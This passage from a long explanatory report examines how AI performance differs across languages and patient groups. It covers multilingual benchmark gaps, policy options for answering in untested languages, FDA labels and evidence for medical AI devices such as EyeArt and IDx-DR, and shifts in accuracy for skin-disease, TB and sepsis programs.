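| Translation | 70.2 | 43.6 | 68.5 | 39.1 |
| Average of all seven tasks | 85.1 | 66.0 | 80.6 | 43.5 |

These models date from 2024, so the scores do not describe current systems. They do show how much a gap can depend on the task. GPT-4o was only 8 points worse at recognizing that a customer wanted to freeze a bank account, but more than 31 points worse at school mathematics. The bottom row averages accuracy with a translation score, so 66.0 is not the percentage of questions the model got right. The mathematics test has only 250 questions per language, so the score for any one language has a margin of error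 of about 6 points.

The choice of model mattered far more for speakers of African languages than for English speakers. Gemma 2 was 4.5 points behind GPT-4o in English and 22.5 points behind in the African languages. This is a reason to be cautious about Somide's advice that builders can choose a cheaper tokeniser without worrying about quality. Somide based this advice on finding no correlation between token counts and accuracy, but measured accuracy only for GPT-4o, so the data cannot show how much accuracy a builder would lose by switching models.

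Alhanai and colleagues tested language models on medical knowledge and everyday reasoning in eight languages: Amharic, Bambara, Igbo, Sepedi, Shona, Sesotho, Setswana and Tsonga. Professional translators translated 688 multiple-choice questions about clinical knowledge, college medicine and virology. The reasoning questions asked which of two people or things a sentence referred to. GPT-4o scored between 12.0 and 19.9 points lower in these languages than in English. The medical scores measure exam performance, which is quite different from advising a patient in a clinic.

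*Where Are We?* (2025) introduced Sahara, the broadest collection in this group, with 30 datasets in 517 languages. The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a BLEU score of about 19 when translating into English, but only 9 to 11 when translating from English or French into African languages. BLEU measures how many words and phrases match a human translation. It gives lower scores to languages with long, complex words, because one wrong ending makes the whole word count as wrong, so the drop probably overstates the difference. Still, the result agrees with other evidence that models understand these languages better than they write them.

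### How far newer models have closed the gap

Burkert and colleagues offer the best evidence of progress, because they tested models released between May 2024 and June 2026 on the same sentences in every language. Across those releases, the trend in average score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for the ten lowest-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for the high-resource languages, so the gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.34. The best recent models reached about 0.74 on the low-resource languages. The early part of the trend is uncertain because few of the models predate 2025, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

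Some of the improvement comes from reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. When Burkert and colleagues switched reasoning on, translation improved in all 27 comparisons, by 0.05 on average. Lundin and colleagues also found that reasoning models did better in African languages and narrowed the accuracy gap.

Other studies from 2026 found that large gaps remained:

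- In *Left Behind* (2026), which examined 2,000 answers, models scored 13.8 to 16.7 points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English.
- Skorobogat and colleagues found that leading open models scored above 88 on translation through high-resource languages but below 50 through low-resource ones. Translators generally regard anything below 80 as needing human review.
- The best model in *Nsanku* averaged 26.9 for Ghanaian languages and the median model 13.7. Part of the test used scripture, so some of the low scores may be due to the reference translations.
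- *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compared three popular models by region, and African languages had the lowest average for all three.

The gap in performance between languages varies greatly by language and model. Someone using a leading commercial model in Swahili may have little trouble with ordinary requests, while someone using a free open model in Fijian may get text that is barely usable. Published averages of multilingual performance are little use to either person.

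### Why the tests themselves fall short

Many multilingual tests measure mathematics or general knowledge more than language. Skorobogat and colleagues studied a translated mathematics competition that developers often use to compare models. Across six versions of leading open models, scores on the translated test closely followed scores on an English one (a correlation of 0.94) but were almost unrelated to users' ratings of the models' answers. When the researchers read one model's mistakes in French, Russian and Thai, they found that every one came from faulty reasoning rather than from misunderstanding the question.

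Like Burkert and colleagues, they recommend testing models by translating text into another language and back, and they found that scores on this test agreed closely with user ratings. But they checked this with only six model versions and seven widely used languages, including Chinese, French and Spanish, so it is less clear whether it holds for a language like Fijian.

Translating a test from English can make its results less reliable. Alhanai and colleagues asked speakers whether the translated reasoning questions would seem strange, incoherent or disrespectful in ordinary conversation. They classed about a fifth as culturally inappropriate, although the translations were good enough to understand. *Where Are We?* notes that Yoruba has relatively few adjectives, so an English adjective may become a noun or a verb, and the label that was correct for the English sentence may no longer fit.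 A model can therefore lose marks on such questions without being bad at Yoruba. A model that scores well on sentences full of English loanwords may also not do as well on the Yoruba that people speak.

Scoring translations is also difficult. Ojo and colleagues acknowledge that common automatic scores sometimes agree poorly with human judgement. More sophisticated scoring programs exist, but they do not cover many of the languages in AfroBench, so the people who most need a reliable score have to use the cruder ones.

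Developers increasingly use one AI model to grade another, which can hide the gap between languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that AI judges were more lenient in lower-resource languages. When the same pass mark was used for 23 languages, pass rates differed between languages by up to 19.6 points with GPT-4.1-mini judging safety questions, and by up to 32.7 points with Qwen3-32B. Hindi and Hebrew received some of the most generous grades and English some of the strictest. A developer who trusted these grades could conclude that the Hindi service was better than the English one.

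A model that is weak in a language may miss mistakes when it judges text in that language. Burkert and colleagues also asked models whether sentences were grammatical. Professional linguists had written the sentences to test rules that English lacks, and the researchers kept the hardest. Most models did about as well as guessing, and they missed errors more often than they flagged correct sentences. They did much better on ordinary errors, so they can judge some grammar, but the result is a reason not to rely on a model to check its own writing in Khmer.

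Translating into a language and back avoids this problem, because the judge only has to compare two English sentences. Burkert and colleagues checked their AI judges against three professional linguists and found that the judges agreed with the linguists about as well for low-resource languages as for high-resource ones. But the linguists were native English speakers who also saw only the English, so nobody had to read the Fijian in between. A clumsy Fijian sentence can come back as good English, especially if the same model does both translations.

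Research on using language models to judge other models' output favors high-resource languages, as do the models being judged. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) surveyed 33 papers. Low-resource languages made up at least half of the languages in only 8 of them.

Most languages have no useful test. Of Sahara's 517 languages, only 45 appear in more than one dataset. For most of the others, the only data are for language identification, so testers can check whether a model recognises the language but not whether it can answer a question in it. Alhanai and colleagues count 2,123 native African languages, which leaves about 1,600 outside Sahara.

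Official status helps a language get into the tests. Amharic, an official language of Ethiopia, has 11 datasets in Sahara, more than any other language. Burkert and colleagues also required a widely accepted written standard, because without one, educated speakers may disagree about what is correct. They excluded Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two writing systems. This makes sense for a grammar test, but it leaves tens of millions of Kurdish speakers out of the results. Programmes that pay speakers to create new datasets are filling some of these gaps.

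### What "supported" means

When a company calls a language "supported", it may mean that the menus are in that language, that it has measured the model's answers in it, or that it has switched on a particular feature for it. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic gave scores for 14 languages besides English, as percentages of each model's English score on a translated knowledge test. It encouraged developers to test any other language they needed. These scores are more informative than a bare list of supported languages, but Skorobogat and colleagues' objection still applies because the test mostly measures knowledge.

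In 2025, OpenAI's guide to its speech-recognition service listed just under 60 languages, although the underlying model had been trained on 98. The list included only languages with a word error rate below 50%, which allows almost one mistake for every two words spoken. Swahili was included, but Hausa was not. According to the guide, the model would still return results for unlisted languages, but the quality would be low.

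A chatbot answers in languages the company does not list as supported because nothing in the software stops it. Its training data contains small amounts of text in hundreds of languages, and the same network processes them all. The list does not restrict the chatbot unless the company adds a language identifier, which can misidentify languages.

Unlike text, voice has to be added one language at a time, because a company needs recordings of many speakers to recognise what people say and a synthetic voice that pronounces the answer properly. Google launched Gemini Live, its spoken assistant, in English in August 2024 and announced a wider release in more than 40 languages that October. By contrast, Burkert and colleagues describe developers as deploying text models in a hundred languages or more. The stricter limit on voice protects users from speech they cannot understand, but it most affects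 people who cannot read, since they cannot switch to typing.

Lists of supported countries have little to do with how well a model knows the local language. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, although Chinese is among the languages that models handle best. In 2023 it blocked users in Italy for about a month after the country's data-protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. In 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies anywhere whose majority owners were in unsupported regions such as China, citing legal, regulatory and security risks. Yoruba speakers in Nigeria, by contrast, are allowed to use these services, but the models are much weaker in Yoruba.

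### Four policies for an untested language

Suppose a government office puts a chatbot on its website, and 1,000 people ask it questions in a language nobody has tested it in. The office could have the chatbot refuse to answer, answer with a warning, use machine translation to and from English, or answer as usual.

In this invented case, the model answers correctly 60% of the time in this language and 95% of the time in English. Machine translation preserves the meaning of 90% of questions translated into English and 85% of answers translated back, so the translated service is right about 73% of the time (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85). A warning leads 30% of people to ignore the answer, whether it is right or wrong.

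| Policy | People who use a right answer | People who use a wrong answer | People with no answer they use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Answer with a warning | 420 | 280 | 300 |
| Answer through translation | 727 | 273 | 0 |
| Answer as usual | 600 | 400 | 0 |

Answering as usual gives 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, so it is better than refusing only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may well be true of office opening hours, but it is unlikely to be true of a deadline for an asylum appeal, where a wrong date could make someone lose their case. Translation raises the limit to about 2.7 times.

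Refusing lets people know they need to look elsewhere. But a system may serve an untested language well, as the high score for Maltese suggests, and refusing also prevents harmless uses such as drafting a letter that the writer can check. The office would also have to recognise the language reliably, or it would turn away people who write a supported language in an unusual dialect.

Warnings are popular because they are easy to add. In this example, a warning has the same effect as refusing some people and answering the rest as usual. It stops 120 people from using a wrong answer and 180 from using a right one. Its value will always fall between those of the two policies unless people can apply it selectively, for example by trusting the chatbot about opening hours and phoning about deadlines. A useful warning would therefore name the kinds of question that need checking and give the phone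 number. A person who speaks the language should write it, because the model can't be trusted to word it correctly.

Translation does best in the table only because the hypothetical translator is fairly good. Translation beats a direct answer when the share of meaning that survives both translations is greater than the model's accuracy in the user's language divided by its accuracy in English, which here is 0.60/0.95, or 63%. In Alhanai and colleagues' tests, the difference between machine translation and direct use was not always statistically significant. Their questions were multiple-choice, so the model did not have to write an explanation for translation back into the user's language, which is usually the harder direction. An untested language may have no decent translation program at all.

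Somide prefers answering directly where the model is good enough, because translation adds delay and can distort the meaning. Yao and colleagues, however, found that more requests in other languages could go through automatically when they were translated into English. The office could also show the English answer beside the translation, so that a bilingual relative can check it.

Most chatbots now answer as usual in these languages. This gives people the most freedom, and many know their chatbot's limits from experience. It works badly when people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, which is often why they asked. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, can also be weaker in these languages.

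For a real untested language, the office would not know any of the percentages in this example, so it could not choose sensibly between the policies. A test of just 300 questions would help a great deal, because the office could use it to estimate the model's accuracy to within about 6 points. Alhanai and colleagues paid $11,232 to have their medical questions translated, or about $1,400 per language for 688 questions, so translating 300 might cost around $600. The office would also have to pay fluent speakers to mark the answers, which could easily cost more than the translation. For most languages with a few million speakers, the total would still be a small expense for a government or a large AI company.

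## What medical AI is authorised for, and on whom it was tested

A chatbot can answer in a language that nobody has tested it in, but before a company can sell a program for diagnosing disease in the United States, it must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) which patients the program is for. This description is often only a few lines long, but it can exclude many people.

### One authorisation, line by line

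EyeArt, a program from the Californian company Eyenuk, looks for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye. The FDA authorised version 2.2.0 in June 2023. The indications for use, which FDA (2023) published with a summary of the company's tests, run to two sentences. Nearly every phrase in them excludes somebody:

| Wording | Who is outside |
|---|---|
| "for use by healthcare providers" | People who want to test themselves at home |
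| "more than mild diabetic retinopathy" | People with a different eye disease, such as glaucoma |
| "adults" | Children and teenagers |
| "diagnosed with diabetes" | People who have diabetes but do not know it |
| "not been previously diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy" | Anyone with known retinopathy, however mild |
| Three named cameras, two from Canon and one from Topcon | Patients whose clinic has a different camera |

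Most of these limits are easy to defend. People with known retinopathy, for example, should already be seeing a specialist. But the wording can change with little explanation. The previous version of EyeArt excluded only people with a diagnosis of *more than mild* retinopathy, so the update newly excluded patients with known mild disease. The FDA's summary treats the Topcon camera as the main difference between the versions and gives no reason for excluding these patients.

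The FDA's device division counts everyone under 22 as a child, according to Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (2026). Eyenuk's study accepted only people aged 22 or over, so a 19-year-old, whom most doctors would consider an adult, was too young to take part.

The study also excluded anyone with lasting visual impairment, a past blockage in the blood vessels of the retina, or earlier laser treatment to the retina. Some of these people still fit the indications, such as a patient who has had such a blockage but has never been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy.

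Eyenuk added the Topcon camera after a study that enrolled 246 people and measured accuracy in 171 of them. EyeArt detected 95.9% of the eyes with more than mild retinopathy using the Canon cameras, and 94.4% using the Topcon. As in the earlier example of cameras A and B, a company can sometimes bring a new camera inside the boundary with a fairly small study. The study is much weaker evidence about different patients, because 147 of the 171 people were White, 18 were Black and one was Asian.

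### What the label binds

The indications limit what a maker may claim about its device. In its letter to Eyenuk, the FDA warned that a device's labelling "must be truthful and not misleading", so the company may not advertise EyeArt for teenagers or for a fourth camera. Some companies seem to exceed these limits. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which the descriptions of nearly a fifth of AI devices on the US market included abilities missing from their indications.

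Doctors are generally free to use a device outside its indications (off-label use), so for them most of EyeArt's limits exist only in writing. The software enforces one limit by checking each photograph and giving no result if the quality is too poor. The FDA's summary describes no similar check on the patient's age or medical history.

The quality check affects some clinics more than others. When Eyenuk ran the new version on photographs from an earlier study of 655 people, the software gave a result for 88.4% of eyes with undilated pupils. The figure rose to 99.1% once staff had used eye drops to widen the pupils where necessary. A clinic that cannot give the drops would therefore get no result for about one eye in nine, instead of one in a hundred.

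### Clearance by equivalence

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the FDA's three main routes to market. Premarket approval is the strictest and is mainly for devices that could seriously injure someone. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The 510(k) route is for devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate.

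Nearly all medical AI devices authorised by the FDA go through the 510(k) route. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the 903 AI devices on the FDA's public list in August 2024 and found that 877 were authorised through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and two through premarket approval.

To use 510(k), a company must show that its device has the same intended use as the predicate and that any technical differences raise no new kinds of question about safety or effectiveness. It does not always need a new clinical study. The median review takes 134 days, compared with 264 for De Novo, according to Zapotoczny and colleagues. There is a good case for not always requiring a new study, because a company that redesigns a device's menu should not have to repeat a large trial.

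But a gap in the first device's evidence can pass to later ones. IDx-DR, another test for diabetic retinopathy, was authorised through De Novo in 2018 as the first device of its type. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the FDA's decision, the trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The program detected more than mild retinopathy in 87% of those who had it and ruled it out in 90% of those who did not.

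Only 1.6% of the participants, or about 14 people, were Asian. If retinopathy was as common among them as among the rest, about three had it. Even if the program detected all three, it could still miss up to 63% of cases among Asian patients, at 95% confidence. The FDA's decision states that race had no significant effect on detection, but a statistical test with so few Asian participants could hardly have found one. The evidence is better for African American patients, because nearly 60 African American participants probably had the disease.

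Later versions of IDx-DR relied on clinical data from the same patients. For a 2021 update, the company ran a usability study and cited the 2018 trial for clinical data, according to Innolitics. For the version the FDA cleared in 2022, it ran the new software on data from the original trial, according to Innolitics. Reusing the data is a fair way to check that an update has not made the program worse, but it adds no patients, so the uncertainty about Asian patients was as large in 2022 as in 2018.

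Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) that evidence gaps spread in this way through whole chains of devices. Sometimes the chain leads back to a device without AI. Almarie and colleagues traced the predicates of devices that the FDA cleared in 2024 and found that about a third did not use machine learning.

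A device authorised as equivalent to an earlier one may still have to be tested. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it set conditions for every later device of the same type. Makers have to supply clinical data and measure how much the results vary between users and between cameras. They also have to describe the patients they tested, but the conditions do not require separate results by age, sex or race.

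The route may also encourage makers to copy the patient limits of earlier devices. A company can easily compare its device with the predicate if both are for the same patients, but it needs new evidence to add children. AEYE-DS, which the FDA cleared in 2024, is for people aged 22 or over with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, according to Eyes On Eyecare's *FDA clears first-ever fully autonomous AI portable DR screening* (2024). PharmaShots' *iHealthScreen Reports FDA Clearance of iPredict-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* reported that the FDA cleared iPredict-DR in July 2026 (FDA, 2026), again for adults with no previous diagnosis. Clinics can now choose between several makers' tests, but the tests are for nearly the same patients.

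### What makers report about their tests

When the FDA authorises a device, it usually publishes a summary of the evidence. Several teams have reviewed these summaries to see how much makers report. They all started from the FDA's list of AI devices, so the later reviews include most of the devices in the earlier ones, and adding their totals together would count those devices more than once.

Windecker and colleagues found that 505 of the 903 devices had a reported clinical performance study. For another 218, the summary stated that no such study had been done, and for 180 it was unclear whether one had. At least 193 of the 505 studies used existing data. Only 41 were prospective, meaning researchers collected new data for the study, and 12 were randomised. The remaining summaries did not report the study design.

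Far fewer makers reported anything about particular groups, but the percentages depend heavily on what the reviewers counted:

| Review | Devices | What the reviewers looked for | Number | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691, to July 2023 | Separate results by sex | 49 | 7.1% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691, to July 2023 | Separate results by race or ethnicity | 17 | 2.5% |
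| Windecker and colleagues | 903, to August 2024 | Clinical performance study | 505 | 55.9% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, to August 2024 | Sex-specific data in that study | 145 | 16.1% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168, authorised in 2024 | Sex of the people tested | 73 | 43.5% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168, authorised in 2024 | Race or ethnicity of the people tested | 26 | 15.5% |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, to December 2025 | Link to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
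| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, to December 2025 | Trial of outcomes that matter to patients | 3 | 0.2% |

Windecker and colleagues report 28.7% for sex because they divide by the 505 devices with a study. Dividing by all 903 devices gives the 16.1% in the table. Almarie and colleagues' 43.5% is much higher, but it counts summaries that state how many men and women took part, even if they do not show how well the device worked for each sex.

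Lin and colleagues found that 2.5% of devices from before 2021 had separate results for at least one kind of subgroup, compared with 19.3% of later devices.

The number of registered trials is so low partly because Abulibdeh and colleagues counted only studies that they could link to a device on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register. A company that tests its program on stored X-rays has less reason to register the study. The last row counts only trials whose main measure was something like death, serious illness or quality of life. Trials that measure accuracy, such as the 900-person trial of IDx-DR, would not count, however large they are. Companies have tested more than three devices on patients, though a reader who sees only the paper's title could easily conclude otherwise.

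Some devices do not need a trial of this kind. In Zapotoczny and colleagues' review of 952 devices, the three largest groups in radiology were image processing, X-ray tomography and ultrasound, with 395 devices in total. Finding out whether a slightly clearer ultrasound picture saves lives would take a huge trial. It is much more reasonable to require a trial for a program that decides who sees a specialist.

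The studies are often too small to support firm conclusions about subgroups. Lin and colleagues found a median sample size of 300 among devices whose summaries gave one. To show a failure rate below 1% for just one group, a tester needs 299 cases without a failure.

A missing subgroup result does not mean that a program works badly for that group. Companies may have done the analysis and shown it to the FDA without publishing it, and Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such work. The maker of IDx-DR, for example, tested for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity, but the FDA's decision describes these tests in a couple of sentences and gives no detection rate for any group. The reviews therefore cover only what outsiders can find out, which may be much less than the FDA knows. The lack of published results is still a serious problem for a doctor who has to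 decide whether to trust a program with a particular patient.

Recalls do not help much either. In Windecker and colleagues' review, 13 of the 43 recalled devices (30%) had a reported clinical study, compared with 57% of the others. The lack of studies may not explain the recalls, though, because two-thirds of the recalled devices included hardware, compared with a quarter of the rest. Lin and colleagues list reasons for recall that include a weak battery and a probe handle that could crack, neither of which is related to who was in the test data.

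### Whom the trials leave out

Trial registrations list who is excluded, so they show exclusions more clearly than the FDA's summaries do. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 34 registered trials. Almost every trial excluded children. Five of the 12 cardiovascular trials (42%) and one of the three radiology trials (33%) barred pregnant women. Trials also frequently excluded people who did not speak English and people with a mental impairment, especially in neurology.

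Only nine of the 34 trials reported results by subgroup. Five reported them by sex, four by age, three by race or ethnicity, and none by language.

Researchers often have understandable reasons for these exclusions. Pregnancy changes the body in ways that can complicate a heart study, and a trial may be unsafe for the mother or baby. People also have to understand a study before they can agree to take part, and a hospital may not have the money for translated forms and interpreters. But the people left out still become ill, and Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that doctors may use heart monitors and imaging programs in obstetric emergencies even though the trials excluded pregnant women.

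How much an exclusion matters depends on the device. A photograph of the retina looks the same whatever language the patient speaks, so a trial limited to English speakers can probably show how accurately a program reads it, but not whether a patient who speaks only Spanish would understand the result and go to a specialist. If a program assesses speech or memory, the patient's language could affect how accurately it assesses them, and a trial limited to English speakers would be poor evidence for anyone else.

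### Labels for children

Two reviews counted the devices labelled for children and reached very different totals. Zapotoczny and colleagues found 42 among 952 devices (4.4%), five of them exclusively for children. *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Brewster, Nagy and colleagues, 2024) found 149 among 876 (17%).

Most of the difference is probably due to vague labels. Zapotoczny and colleagues counted the 42 devices with a specific age range below 18 separately from 102 that were for "all ages" or mentioned children only in general terms. Together they total 144, close to Brewster and colleagues' total. The indications for a further 565 devices did not mention age. A doctor could read this omission as permission to use the device on a child, or as a sign that nobody had considered children.

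A label that includes children does not mean that the maker tested the device on any. Brewster and colleagues checked the summaries for the 149 devices:

| Who was in the test data | Devices labelled for children |
|---|---|
| Some children | 28 |
| Adults only | 22 |
| Not clear from the summary | 99 |

The labels of the 22 devices in the second row are broader than the published evidence. This may be harmless if the device only sharpens an image, but it is more worrying if the device has to recognise disease in organs that are still growing. The 99 devices in the last row could belong in either of the other rows. Twelve devices without a label for children had test data that included children.

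### When the label is too narrow

A broad label can expose children to a device that may not work for them, while a narrow one can leave them with no authorised device even when there is some evidence that it would help. Zapotoczny and colleagues found no AI device for eye disease labelled specifically for children, although children with diabetes need eye examinations too. When the FDA limited IDx-DR to adults in 2018, the application had used no evidence about children, so the FDA had not rejected any.

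Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, tested an AI eye-examination system that the FDA had not cleared for anyone aged 21 or under. They recruited 164 people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, who had not had an eye examination in the previous six months. Half had an AI examination during their clinic visit. The others were told why eye examinations matter and referred to an eye specialist. All 81 people in the AI group completed an examination. In the other group, only 18 of 82 (22%) did so within six months.

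Much of this advantage came from convenience, since the AI group did not have to make another appointment. A nurse could also have taken the photographs on the spot and sent them to a specialist, but Wolf and colleagues did not compare the program with this alternative. At least one author was also affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR. But a difference of 78 percentage points is very large, and missed appointments are a common reason young people go unexamined.

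The AI examination found possible disease in 25 people, 16 of whom then saw a specialist. A retina specialist's review of the photographs showed that the program had caught every case, but its specificity was 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 were false alarms. Families would have lost time on these visits, and some would have worried unnecessarily. This harm is probably smaller than that of leaving nearly four-fifths of the young people unexamined.

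A children's clinic could use IDx-DR off-label, but it would have to justify the decision itself, and the maker could not advertise the program for that use. The usual remedy is for the company to apply for a wider label, but Zapotoczny and colleagues found that only 7 of 372 companies had done this to add children to an existing device's label.

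## What happens when medical AI is used on other populations

A patient can meet every criterion on a medical AI program's label and still differ from the people its maker tested it on. The disease may be rarer where the patient lives, or the clinic may have an older camera. These differences often occur together, so a hospital that gets poor results may not know what to fix.

### Different patients

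Programs that recognise skin disease are the best-known example. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021) tested leading programs on photographs of people with varied skin tones and laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. The programs' AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5, was 29% to 40% lower than in their original tests. A program that started at 0.90 would drop to between 0.54 and 0.64. The researchers attributed the drop to dark skin and uncommon diseases, and found that special training methods could not correct it without more diverse images.

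A program could give a dark-skinned patient with eczema a wrong answer because it was trained on few photographs of dark-skinned people, or because it was trained on none of eczema. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the two causes. They compared skin tones using Daneshjou and colleagues' 656 photographs, and tested the effect of changing the diseases using 6,517 photographs from another American collection, mostly of conditions other than cancer.

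| Model | Trained on | Accuracy on cancer-related images | Accuracy on other skin conditions | Gap between best and worst skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer model | Skin cancer images | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP | Skin images with text | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| MONET | Skin images with text | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 | Ordinary photographs | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

Guessing would score about 0.13 on the cancer-related images and 0.14 on the other conditions. The cancer model was therefore only slightly better than guessing on the other conditions, which make up most of a typical clinic's cases, and it did worse on them than a model trained on ordinary photographs.

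The evidence on skin tone is much weaker. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 on the darkest, but each group had only 55 to 77 test images. The difference between the best and worst of three groups can't be negative, so with groups this small, chance alone could easily produce a gap of about 0.1. The study doesn't rule out a serious skin-tone gap, but its results are a good reason to collect pictures of eczema and scabies as well as pictures of different skin tones, and the same clinics could often supply both.

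Newer models still fall short. With only ten labelled examples of each type of condition, DermLIP's score rose to 0.41, which is still too low for a clinic to rely on. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025) reports a dermatologist's assessment of SkinGPT-4, a language model for skin disease, in which diagnostic accuracy differed by 10 percentage points between the lightest and darkest skin tones.

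### Different disease frequency

A program can read images equally well in two places and still produce mostly true alarms in one and mostly false alarms in the other. Sensitivity is the share of sick people for whom it raises an alarm, and specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. Then:

share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × frequency) / (sensitivity × frequency + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency))

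Software that looks for tuberculosis (TB) gives each chest X-ray a score, and people who score above a chosen threshold have a laboratory test. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people in Uganda with a product called qXR. At the maker's recommended threshold, they estimated a sensitivity of 79.1% and a specificity of 94.8%. If these figures held everywhere, screening 10,000 people would give:

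| Share with TB | People with TB | Cases found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 791 | 468 | 63% |
| 1% | 100 | 79 | 515 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 519 | 1.5% |

The first programme would need fewer than two laboratory tests to find each case, and the last would need about 67. Software that is good value in a crowded prison could be very poor value in a city with little TB.

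Sensitivity and specificity also change in practice. Most people in the Ugandan study had no cough, and healthy lungs are easy to identify as free of TB. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven products on 3,901 adults in seven countries, all of whom had been coughing for at least two weeks. At thresholds that caught 90% of cases, the best product had a specificity of 73.5%, and qXR had at least 70%. In the Ugandan study, qXR had a specificity of about 84% at almost the same sensitivity. In a clinic where one patient in ten has TB, 38% of alarms would be correct with the Ugandan figures, compared with about 26% with the figures from coughing patients. Such a clinic probably has many coughing patients, so the lower estimate is more realistic.

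### Different equipment and surroundings

Google's program for diabetic eye disease did well on stored photographs before clinics in Thailand used it. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested the program on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all clear enough to grade. This was a reasonable way to compare the program with human graders, but it left out the unclear photographs that cause clinics the most trouble.

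Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. They found that conditions at the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. Poor images and internet connections led to rejections, so some patients could not get a reading from a system that was accurate on good photographs.

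The Thai program later had better results. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 of its patients and found 94.7% accuracy in detecting eye disease that threatened sight. Retina specialists also checked every image as a safety measure, but Thailand had only about 200 of them for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, so they could hardly do this for everyone.

The study is good evidence that the program could read photographs of Thai patients' eyes. It is weaker evidence that clinics had solved their practical problems, because it ended in March 2020 and its referral figure, nearly a third of patients, combines people with eye disease, people with poor eyesight and people whose photographs were unreadable. A clinic deciding whether to buy a better camera would need a separate count of patients with unreadable photographs.

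### Different work routines

A program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a widely known American example of medical AI that worked poorly outside its maker's tests. Epic, which supplies electronic medical records, released the program in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers tested it from 2021 onwards and found AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

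One suspected cause was that the program used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so an alarm at that point adds little. The signal also depends on how quickly doctors at a particular hospital prescribe.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version beat the old one at all four, although the results still varied a good deal:

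| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score threshold that caught 60% of cases | Share of alarms that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The program had its highest AUC at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital that treats many patients who cannot pay, so a poorer population doesn't always get the worse service. Wong and colleagues think the program is better at recognising sepsis that starts before a patient reaches hospital. The university hospitals in Michigan and Oregon had sicker patients, who more often developed sepsis during their stay. The program's performance also showed no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what sepsis rates explained.

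If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, because many of those patients scored below 37.

Hospital routines also affected which patients got a useful score. During a patient's first hour, the program needs a blood count result to give a reliable prediction. The study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count result, and they made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The table therefore overstates the program's performance most at Michigan. Faster blood tests might help the excluded patients more than a better model would.

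All four health systems trained the new version on their own records, so the study can't show how well it works at a hospital that lacks the staff or data to do the same. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

### Tuberculosis screening and local thresholds

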